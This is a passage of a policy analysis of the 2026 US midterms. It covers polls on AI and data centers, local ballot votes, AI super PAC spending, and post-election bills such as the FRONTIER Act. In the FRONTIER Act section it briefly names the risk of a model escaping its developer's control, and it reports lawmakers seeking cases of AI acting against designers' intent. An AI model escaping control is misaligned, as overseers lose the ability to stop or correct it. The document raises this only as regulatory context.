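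Annenberg's surveys are the best test of whether voters connected the two issues. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between its spring and summer surveys, but the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years was 39%, also statistically unchanged. So people turned against data centers without becoming more worried about AI in general. But these questions don't measure how much people care about the issue, so some of the 68% may have started to care more about regulation without changing their answer. Annenberg also finished its interviews on July 19, before most of the ads ran.

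There is better evidence for the reverse, that dislike of AI leads people to dislike data centers. In August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, asked 2,007 adults about data centers built for different purposes. A majority supported building them for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was training AI models (ITIF 2026). Office space for an AI laboratory also got less support than data centers for banking, even though an office doesn't threaten local water supplies. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called data centers "a physical manifestation" of people's issues with AI. Those issues could include lost jobs, distrust of billionaires or fear of losing control, and ITIF's comparison doesn't separate them.

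A construction pause could still slow the development of dangerous AI, even if its supporters only want lower bills, because companies need computing power to train and run models. A pause in one state would probably have a small effect, since companies could build data centers in another, and Trump wrote that plenty of other places wanted them. A national pause could have a much larger effect. But a politician who only wants to calm angry neighbors can more easily make companies pay for their own power and water and let them keep building.

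## November 2026: what voters said and how they voted

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of Congress, and several candidates who had campaigned against data centers won governorships and Senate seats. Polls taken around the election seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. One found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, while another found that 1% named AI as what drove their vote. In local votes directly on data centers, opponents won almost everywhere. None of those votes was about AI safety, so the evidence on that comes from polls and from how candidates backed by AI-funded groups did.

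### Why one poll found 56% and another 1%

The 56% comes from NBC News's exit poll, in which 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though "not the most crucial issue". The two findings are probably not independent, since American networks have long shared exit polls and both NBC and CBS found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community.

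The 1% comes from the Republican polling firm Cygnal. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent", as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The word "option" suggests that people chose from a list, but Mills doesn't give the exact question or say how many people answered it.

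NBC asked how much of a factor each issue was, so people could call any number of issues crucial or major. Corruption in government got 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74% and immigration enforcement 73%. Together with the 56%, these add up to 382%, so the average voter gave a high rating to nearly four of the five issues. Cygnal seems to have asked voters for only the issue that mattered most to them. A voter who was angry about prices and also disliked data centers could answer both polls truthfully and be counted in NBC's 56% but not in Cygnal's 1%.

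The AP Voter Poll is a useful check because it surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Lundry reports that about one in four of them called AI data centers "crucial", far fewer than said so of corruption or the cost of living. That is very close to the 23% who gave the strongest answer in NBC's exit poll. The 56% looks larger mainly because it also includes people who chose the second-strongest answer.

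| Poll | What people answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | How much of a factor AI and data centers were | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | The same kind of question, about AI data centers | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and then how much | 33% influenced |
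| TrueDot, whole sample | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC poll in October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |

The most informative of these polls is TrueDot's, an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters taken just before the election. TrueDot randomly split the sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In the first half, 57% reported an influence, compared with 33% in the second.

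OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but that can't explain the 24-point gap, since the same polling company questioned both halves in the same week. With almost a thousand people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. So many people who call an issue a factor are being agreeable, and will say it wasn't one if the pollster makes that answer easy to give. A filter would probably have lowered NBC's 56% as well, though nobody knows by how much. The 33% may be a little low, because some people say no to a filter question to finish the survey faster.

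A third of voters is still a lot for an issue that barely existed two years earlier. But like other questions about whether an issue was a factor in someone's vote, these don't distinguish people who switched their vote from people who would have voted the same way anyway.

It is also unclear how much of the 56% is about AI. Lundry describes NBC's item as "AI and data centers", while CBS News describes it as "AI data centers". If voters heard the second version, they were rating data centers rather than AI itself. By November 6, some coverage had dropped the distinction. EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), a notice from a privacy group, repeats the headline "56% Cite AI in Vote". A member of Congress who saw only that headline could easily think that most voters had based their choice partly on AI policy.

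TrueDot also asked what worried people about data centers. As in earlier polls, higher electricity bills came first (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). "Harms from AI" could mean lost jobs or scams as well as dangerous models. In the same poll, 28% said politicians not listening affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves.

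### AI rules and the voters who wanted them

Navigator, a progressive pollster, surveyed 3,000 people who had voted in the midterms about their priorities and their positions. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports the answers on priorities. Voters could choose up to five issues that had affected their vote for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living led with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy (39%), health care (34%), Social Security and Medicare (33%), corruption (33%) and immigration (30%). AI was not among these leading issues, even though five choices left room for secondary concerns.

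The same voters strongly favored AI rules. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) gave them pairs of opposing statements, and they agreed by 48 points that the country needs more regulation to protect against AI's risks and threats. The split was probably about 74% to 26%, since the two sides of Navigator's other pairs add up to 100%. By 50 points, voters also favored guardrails to keep data centers from raising energy costs.

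The progressive position on health care won by 36 points, a smaller lead than the one for AI regulation, yet about a third of voters put health care among their top five issues. More people said health care had affected their vote than said AI had.

The 48-point margin should be treated with some caution. Navigator wrote both statements in each pair, and respondents apparently had no way to say they were unsure, which makes any lead bigger. The AI statement also doesn't mention a drawback, such as losing ground to China, which made a big difference in Napolitan News Service's March poll. But Navigator's result shows that people who voted in November, and not just the wider public covered by most earlier polls, wanted more AI rules.

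Cygnal's survey found the same pattern on a smaller scale. 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote. Respondents were then asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and according to Mills, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Cygnal works for Republicans, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for a crackdown.

### Votes on data centers alone

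Mills reports that Ballotpedia counted 41 town and county votes on data centers, and that opponents of data centers won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported or allowed construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centers and other large developments.

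Lundry, who built a website to track these votes, counts 47 measures in 10 states and says the restrictive side won 46. Like the other count, his includes 13 measures in which a yes vote would have allowed a data center, and the loss in Harwood. The two counts seem to differ only in that his includes six more restrictions, all of which passed. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in Reason, reports that opponents lost two of 41 measures, but it came out the day after the vote, before counting had finished everywhere.

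Most of the contests weren't close. The restrictive side won 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across all of them. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents had collected signatures to overturn four rezonings for a data center. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings.

These landslides are compatible with the 3% who called data centers their top issue. Like a conditional vote question, a ballot measure separates one issue from party, prices and everything else on which candidates differ. Two people on the same side of the issue vote the same way even if one barely cares and the other thinks about it every day, as long as both fill in that part of the ballot. The results therefore show which side voters are on, with more at stake than in a poll, but not how much they care.

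Republican voters show how a candidate race can hide opposition to data centers. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, along with 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats. Most Republicans still voted for Republican candidates, but when they could vote on a data center separately, many apparently voted against it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas differed little in these votes.

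The towns that voted weren't a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed something and residents are already upset, and Ohio alone had 21 of Lundry's 47. Still, the 73% is close to the 76% opposed in the national exit polls, so the selection may not have distorted the result much. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, gives a lower figure, though still a majority.

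How much people objected depended on what the measure would do:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that never mentions data centers | 5 | 51% |

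The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required any very large data center seeking a tax break to post a bond, and 87% of voters approved it. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a planned data center only by adopting zoning, and that measure passed with just 53%. Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture, and that the vote is closer when they have to approve a procedure.

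That finding is tentative, because it rests on only five procedural measures, one of them decided by 430 voters. But it could matter for AI safety, because laws like SB 53 also consist mostly of procedures. People support such rules when a pollster describes their purpose, but they might be less enthusiastic about the text of a law on a ballot, particularly after a campaign against it.

### What the AI-funded groups spent

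News reports after the election gave several totals for AI money, which measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| $173 million | General election ads about data centers, from all campaigns and groups, by the end of October |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats, over the whole cycle |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main AI networks on the primaries |
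| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending in the general election |
| $4.8 million | The part of Leading the Future's spending that supported Darline Graham in South Carolina |

Almost all of the ads counted in the largest figure attacked data centers, so most of that money did not come from the industry. The $79 million, which Stan takes from Molly White's tracker, is the best total for groups that set out to influence AI policy. Subtracting the $50.7 million for the primaries leaves about $28 million for the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million of this, and Public First probably spent most of the rest. That is only an estimate, because the tracker may include smaller groups that the figure for the primaries leaves out.

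Leading the Future spent roughly $35 million on candidates, with $24.7 million spent by July and another $10 million for the general election. It had announced about $100 million when it started, and it finished the election with just over $20 million. Unpaid pledges and other expenses probably account for the remaining $45 million or so.

The sources also differ slightly on Graham. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts the AI money in her race at $4.5 million, perhaps because it used earlier filings than Stan. The article also implies that Graham received the money, but the super PACs spent it themselves.

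Some accounts also mix AI money with other money from the technology industry. EPIC's notice refers to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Elon Musk and other technology leaders put into Republican campaigns, but those donors care about many things besides AI, including taxes and government contracts. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, has its own goals, so its spending doesn't belong in a total for AI either. The categories do overlap in a few cases. Chris Larsen made his fortune in cryptocurrency but spent $3.3 million to help Alex Bores because of AI. It makes more sense to count that as AI money, since what matters here is the policy the donor was trying to influence.

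Most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats, according to Stan. As in the primaries, it is hard to tell from those victories whether the ads worked. Even if the ads didn't sway any voters, the money may have given the group influence over members of Congress, who might remember who supported them.

### South Carolina, Ohio and Texas

Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs supported Graham, the Republican senator, against Annie Andrews, a Democrat. Andrews's ads called Graham "Data Center Darline" and presented her as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about his data centers than about people's living costs. Andrews won, in what Newsweek calls one of the most shocking results of the night.

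The $4.8 million wasn't enough to save Graham, an incumbent in a usually Republican state, but the result doesn't show that voters punished her for having the AI industry's support. The ads against her combined that support with Trump and the cost of living, which were both hurting Republicans everywhere, and the ads weren't about safety rules for AI models.

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points, after ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In its exit poll of that race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Brown. This doesn't show that the issue helped him. If Ohio was like the rest of the country, about three-quarters of its voters opposed data centers, and a group that large will usually favor the winner whether or not the issue affected its votes.

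The national figures have the same problem. CBS News writes that opposition to data centers "benefited Democratic candidates", since most opponents voted for them, but that proves little. Suppose 53 of every 100 voters chose Democrats and 44 chose Republicans, as in a large poll just before the election. If 87% of those Democrats and 62% of those Republicans oppose data centers, as CBS found for people who identify with each party, the opponents include about 46 Democratic voters and 27 Republican ones. They would therefore favor Democrats by about 63% to 37% even if nobody had considered data centers when choosing a candidate.

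A small number of switched votes could have mattered in Ohio, however. Each person who changes sides moves the margin by two votes, so a five-point lead disappears if 2.5% of voters switch. If 3% of Ohio voters had data centers as their top issue, as in TrueDot's national poll, and a quarter of them switched from Husted to Brown because of it, Brown's lead would have grown by 1.5 points. That is a meaningful shift, but not enough to decide the race. The true effect could have been larger, because Democrats had advertised heavily on the issue in Ohio and some people who put another issue first may have switched too.

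In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt approvals of new data centers, defeated Governor Greg Abbott. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Republicans had long held all three governorships.

Abbott turned against data centers over the summer and still lost. Voters may have thought he changed his mind too late to be believed. But Josh Shapiro changed course in Pennsylvania at about the same time and won another term. Two races are weak evidence, especially since Shapiro had been well ahead all along, but they suggest that a candidate's party mattered more in 2026 than when he stopped welcoming data centers.

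### How much was due to the Democratic wave

Democrats won almost everywhere in November 2026, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to their victories. Xu and colleagues cite a report that the Democratic majority in Congress was the largest in half a century. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a poll of 3,915 likely voters from the last week of October, 60% disapproved of Trump's performance and 46% called the economy poor. Some of the first accounts of the election still gave AI considerable credit. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger about data centers helped fuel Democratic victories.

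CBS News (2026) attributes the Republicans' very poor result mainly to the economy. Most voters said inflation had caused them hardship, and those whose finances had worsened voted Democratic. When Navigator asked people in an open-ended question what message they were sending with their vote, 27% said they wanted change and 24% expressed opposition to Trump.

To isolate the effect of AI, Newsweek rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 were boosters, and Newsweek concluded that the members most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. But it doesn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, and the 13 mean little without that comparison. A reporter's count for NOTUS found that nearly 70% of congressional Republicans were generally positive about AI. If the same share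 were boosters by Newsweek's rating, a random 15 would include about 10 or 11 boosters, and would include 13 or more about one time in eight. The finding is therefore weak evidence at best, and the incumbents who lost were mostly in competitive districts, where a national swing unseats the most incumbents.

In Newsweek's scorecard, the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 out of 5 and Democrats 1.97. A voter who wanted stricter safety rules therefore couldn't get them just by voting for one party, so the Democratic wave can't be read as a vote for AI safety.

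The races in which the two AI networks took part allow a rough comparison. If voters had been punishing politicians for siding with the industry against regulation, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than those the other network supported. But in Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan describes, most Republicans backed by either network lost, and the simplest explanation is their party. The groups chose whom to support, so this isn't a clean test, but the results don't fit well with the idea that positions on AI regulation decided these races.

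The advertising also casts doubt on whether data centers hurt Republicans. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers but believes they did, acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Before the election, operatives in both parties told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats couldn't stand out by attacking them. Democrats may also have used these ads mostly in difficult states, where they would have done worse anyway.

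Reason argues more convincingly that people who named the cost of living as their top issue may have been thinking partly of data centers. Lundry, who is more skeptical, comes close to agreeing. He calls it an affordability election and says data centers were the part of it that voters could see. If voters were thinking of data centers, the 1% and 3% figures understate how much data centers mattered. This reasoning doesn't apply to AI safety, which has no such link to prices.

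A convincing test would compare similar places. Researchers could check, for instance, whether Republicans lost more ground since 2024 in precincts near a proposed data center than in similar precincts farther away. That would still measure only the local effect of data centers. The November contests that got the most attention were no better than the Bores primary as a test of voters' views on AI safety, because they didn't set a clear supporter of a safety law against a clear opponent.

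### How each side interpreted the results

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is partly right, since its rival lost its most expensive competitive race. But Public First also backed Republicans who lost, and its largest known donor is an AI company. The voters who voted out Graham had heard much more about data centers and prices than about whether federal law should override state AI laws.

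Other groups found support for their own causes. Alan Butler, the president of EPIC, called the result a resounding victory. A Hart Research survey commissioned by Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). In July, about half of adults had agreed with neither party on AI policy, so the lead suggests that voters had begun to favor Democrats on the issue. It may also reflect a broader Democratic advantage by November. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that Democrats led on almost every issue in NBC's exit poll, and that voters in Navigator's survey considered them more focused than Republicans on health care, also by 21 points.

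People on the industry's side tended to say that their political spending had failed, rather than that voters had rejected AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The poll OpenAI paid for supports an interpretation that is fairly reassuring for the company, that few people based their votes on data centers and those who did were thinking about their bills. Only 10% of respondents chose data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery prices.

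That interpretation is mostly right about what people voted on, but it may not fully explain why they disliked data centers. In Buchanan's focus groups, people described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would be used to spy on them. When he explained that data centers also run GPS and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard voters say that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. Lower electricity bills wouldn't do much to ease that feeling. Safety rules might, but Mamo's voters weren't asking for any one policy, and he told the webinar that he didn't think policymakers had a robust set of answers for them yet.

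## November and December 2026: what officials said and did after the election

Within days of the election, members of Congress were proposing several AI policies, though the voters Andrew Mamo described weren't asking for any particular one. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so by early December officials had mostly made statements, published outlines and promised hearings. This is some evidence of whether officials talk differently about AI once it starts to look politically risky, but very little evidence of how they will vote.

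### Who talked about what

Democrats planned bills on electricity costs, companies' liability for harm, and independent testing of advanced AI, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne. The table adds statements from Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026), and Broadband Breakfast.

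| Who | Main subject | What they said or proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chuck Schumer, likely Senate majority leader | Data centers | Protect consumers from higher energy costs |
| Rep. Greg Landsman, Ohio Democrat | Data centers | One "mega" bill on electricity costs, water use and secrecy |
| Sen. Josh Hawley, Missouri Republican | Data centers | A nationwide moratorium |
| President Trump | Wealth from AI | Work with states that "want to become RICH" |
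| Rep. Greg Casar, Texas Democrat | AI companies | Make executives testify under oath |
| Rep. Lori Trahan, Massachusetts Democrat | AI safety | Independent tests against safety standards, and clearer liability |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders | AI safety | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Sen. Elissa Slotkin, Michigan Democrat | AI safety | A joint House and Senate committee, like the one for atomic energy formed in 1946 |
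| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI safety and China | "Strong regulation" at home and limits on chip exports |

Reporters chose whom to quote, so the people in the table aren't a representative sample. Still, they mention AI safety more often than one would expect after a campaign whose ads were mostly about power bills. None of them made jobs or children the main subject, although child safety had been the best argument against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

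Several of these Democrats had taken similar positions before the election. Sanders announced his bill in March. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, had campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report cases in which their AI had done things its designers didn't intend. Even if the election changed none of their minds, it gave their party control of committees and the power to compel testimony.

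Trahan may have changed her emphasis slightly. In July she said her bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In November her deputy chief of staff described her plans to Reuters, whose account covered safety standards and liability but not competitiveness. This is weak evidence of a change, because the account is a reporter's paraphrase of an aide.

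Among Republicans, Hawley took the boldest new position. On November 11 he became the "highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium" on data centers, according to Politico, as quoted by Mathis. He was already a critic of big tech companies and wasn't up for reelection in 2026, so fear of losing his seat can't explain much of his decision. His new position also concerned data centers, the part of AI that voters had noticed.

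A few House Republicans did take up AI safety. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is starting an AI safety caucus with two Democrats, and Celeste Maloy of Utah helped write an outline for a safety law. These Republicans' statements don't show what Greg Abbott, Jon Husted and Darline Graham concluded from losing to opponents who had attacked them over data centers.

The White House seems to have changed least since the election, though it had already started using new vocabulary in September. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes an accord that Trump's administration announced on September 29, after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated language for it. Companies promised to run their own safeguards, with outside audits and board oversight, but the accord created no regulator. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace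 "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The accord fits what Jacobs and Shapiro call crafted talk, since the administration adopted the language of safeguards five weeks before an election without making any of them mandatory.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, predates the election. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. It covers the risk of a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps to build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The bill divides developers into three groups, and larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones plus additional ones (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

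| Developers | Duties added |
| --- | --- |
| Any that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, have an outside auditor check compliance every year, and report catastrophic risks, including from models they use only internally |
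| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed organization to keep assessing whether their precautions are adequate |

Precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could therefore accept a fairly dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough, and there is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk. Developers also wouldn't need approval before releasing a model.

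The government's one strong new power would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. For most other violations the limit would be $1 million per day, so a company that broke a rule for a month could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

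But the president can fire the secretary, and the secretary would not have to issue an order. Under a president who opposes mandatory rules, the secretary might not use the power, and the bill gives federal officials no other way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce their general laws.

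This is close to the choice senators avoided in 2025, since the FRONTIER Act leaves child protection alone and overrides mainly the safety laws. Unlike that year's moratorium, though, the Act offers federal rules in exchange, and someone who cares a great deal about AI safety could reasonably prefer one national law with emergency powers to three state laws that rely mostly on disclosure.

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January expires, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

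### Rival plans and the next fight over state laws

| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports, allow emergency orders, override similar state laws | Introduced in July, expires in January unless passed |
| Plan from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | A "sweeping" AI safety law | Outline released November 19 |
| Trahan's plans for 2027 | Test leading models against safety standards, clarify liability | Not yet introduced |
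| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Stop data center construction until Congress passes safeguards | Announced in March, given little chance |
| Landsman's data center bill | Combine proposals on electricity, water and secrecy | Planned for the next Congress |
| White House framework | Override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | Sent to Congress in March |

Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, wrote the outline. Jacobs' office announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outline commits them to much less than a bill would.

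Democrats had disagreed about strategy well before they won. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A leading House Democrat then undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and others who wanted sweeping regulation. With a majority, Democrats have less reason to compromise with Republicans in Congress, but they still need to agree with each other.

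The White House framework justifies preemption partly on foreign policy grounds. It says states should not regulate AI development because that is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with national security implications, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But it would let states keep their zoning power over data centers and their laws that protect children. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state laws on how developers build AI and leave in place those on subjects that voters have organized around. Voter anger may not explain the zoning exception, though, since zoning has always been local.

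Democratic control makes it unlikely that a ban on state AI laws would pass without federal rules to replace them. Industry could still seek preemption in exchange for accepting federal rules, and the dispute would then be over how strict those rules should be.

### China as a reason for restrictions

The competitiveness argument can support restrictions as well as lighter rules. In early December, Congress was considering stricter export controls on AI chips in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The controls would restrict Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies, to keep the United States ahead of China. At a Senate hearing that week, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken its advanced chips to China.

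Amodei uses the same logic to defend safety rules. Newsweek reports that he would accept a pause in advanced AI if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely. Otherwise, he wants the United States to limit chip exports and stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. He argues that this would "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. But the argument also accepts that the race matters and addresses the usual objection to a slowdown, that China would catch up.

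A vote for chip controls wouldn't show that a member of Congress had changed position on AI safety, because a member can want to stop China from getting chips and still oppose every rule for American developers.

### Whether Democrats have a mandate

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI decided few votes but that the election still made strong AI legislation much more likely. Writing the morning after, he expected Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would set tough safety standards, require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and override state laws more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act. He reasons that voters elected Democrats mostly over prices and Trump, and that many Democrats in Congress want AI rules, so such a bill could pass even if voters don't care about AI.

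Hashim adds that Republicans will find it easier to defy Trump after such a defeat, that members will fear the industry's super PACs less, and that AI companies will soften their opposition. The point about super PACs is the weakest, because Leading the Future lost in South Carolina but won most of its safe seats, and Republicans whom Public First supported lost too.

In Newsweek's scorecard of the old Congress, the parties differed much less on AI safety than on data centers. Replacing Republicans with Democrats may therefore change votes on data centers much more than votes on testing models.

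The Senate and the president are further obstacles. While counting continued, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone voted. So Democrats could plausibly pass a safety bill, but it would probably become law only if Trump accepted it.

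Hashim thinks Trump might, particularly if he replaces his advisers and the companies stop objecting. Trump's remark two days later about states getting rich gave no sign of this. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation is more likely than people expect, because a crisis could build support for it and because Democrats could put AI rules in a bill that Congress has to pass every year. Republicans tried that with preemption in the 2025 defense bill and failed, even though they controlled both chambers.

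Franzen is more skeptical, and writes that the result produced "no single Democratic AI mandate". Democrats won Senate seats with very different candidates in states as varied as Kansas, Maine and South Carolina. The polls taken around the election support him. Most voters favored more AI regulation, but few seem to have chosen a candidate because of it.

Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will act, whatever voters think. He argues that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. Zuckerberg's part in the September accord supports his argument, but the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium counts against it.

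### The precedent of social media

Congress has failed to act on anger at technology companies before, as the journalist Casey Newton noted in a column two days after the election (summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). After the 2016 election, many politicians wanted to regulate social media, but Congress never passed meaningful rules, and judges and juries did most of the regulating.

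Newton thinks Democrats could repeat three mistakes. They have no agreed definition of "safe" AI and no plan if Republicans block a bill or Trump vetoes it. The people who want action also rarely talk to each other. More than 800 local groups are fighting data centers, while AI safety super PACs and parents of children harmed by chatbots run separate campaigns. He adds that restricting data centers would mostly delay companies, because they can build elsewhere.

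The comparison is useful, but AI may be easier to regulate than social media in some ways. Republicans complained mainly about censorship on social media and Democrats about false information, so a rule that satisfied one party often offended the other. Voters in both parties want AI safety rules, and Newton himself notes that the industry is now calling for guardrails. But millions of parents saw firsthand what social media did to their children, and that still wasn't enough. Few people have had a comparable experience with a dangerous AI model.

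Congress did pass one major social media law, in 2024, which required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. Lawmakers were able to agree on restricting a company when the reason was China, which suggests that chip controls have a better chance of passing than safety tests on American models.

### Votes that would show a real change

By early December nobody in the new Congress had cast a vote on AI, and hearings will come first. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need new forests for all their subpoenas. Hearings can embarrass companies and produce evidence, but they don't require members to take a side on any rule. Some votes in 2027 would be more informative:

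- **Removing preemption from a safety bill.** An amendment to save SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would show who will defend state safety rules when laws protecting children aren't at risk.
- **Requiring tests or approval before release.** This would go beyond both state laws and the FRONTIER Act. It would be especially interesting to see what Hawley and other critics of data centers do.
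- **Ending debate in the Senate.** The number of Republicans who help reach 60 votes would show whether the issue looks costly to them too.
- **Overriding a veto.** Republicans would have to oppose Trump directly, on the record.

If Congress passes a law on electricity bills and leaves testing for later, that would suggest officials are responding to the part of AI that voters noticed. Trahan and Schumer could then both claim to have acted on AI, though only Schumer's priority would have become law.

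Even a recorded vote may not show what a legislator would do if that vote decided the outcome. California's legislators passed SB 1047 knowing that Newsom would make the final decision, and Ted Cruz voted to remove his own moratorium once it was certain to lose. Democrats who expect a veto can support a strict bill without facing the consequences of its becoming law. Eleven Republican senators voting to override Trump's veto would be much better evidence that the politics of AI safety had changed than 56 Democrats voting for a bill they expect him to veto.
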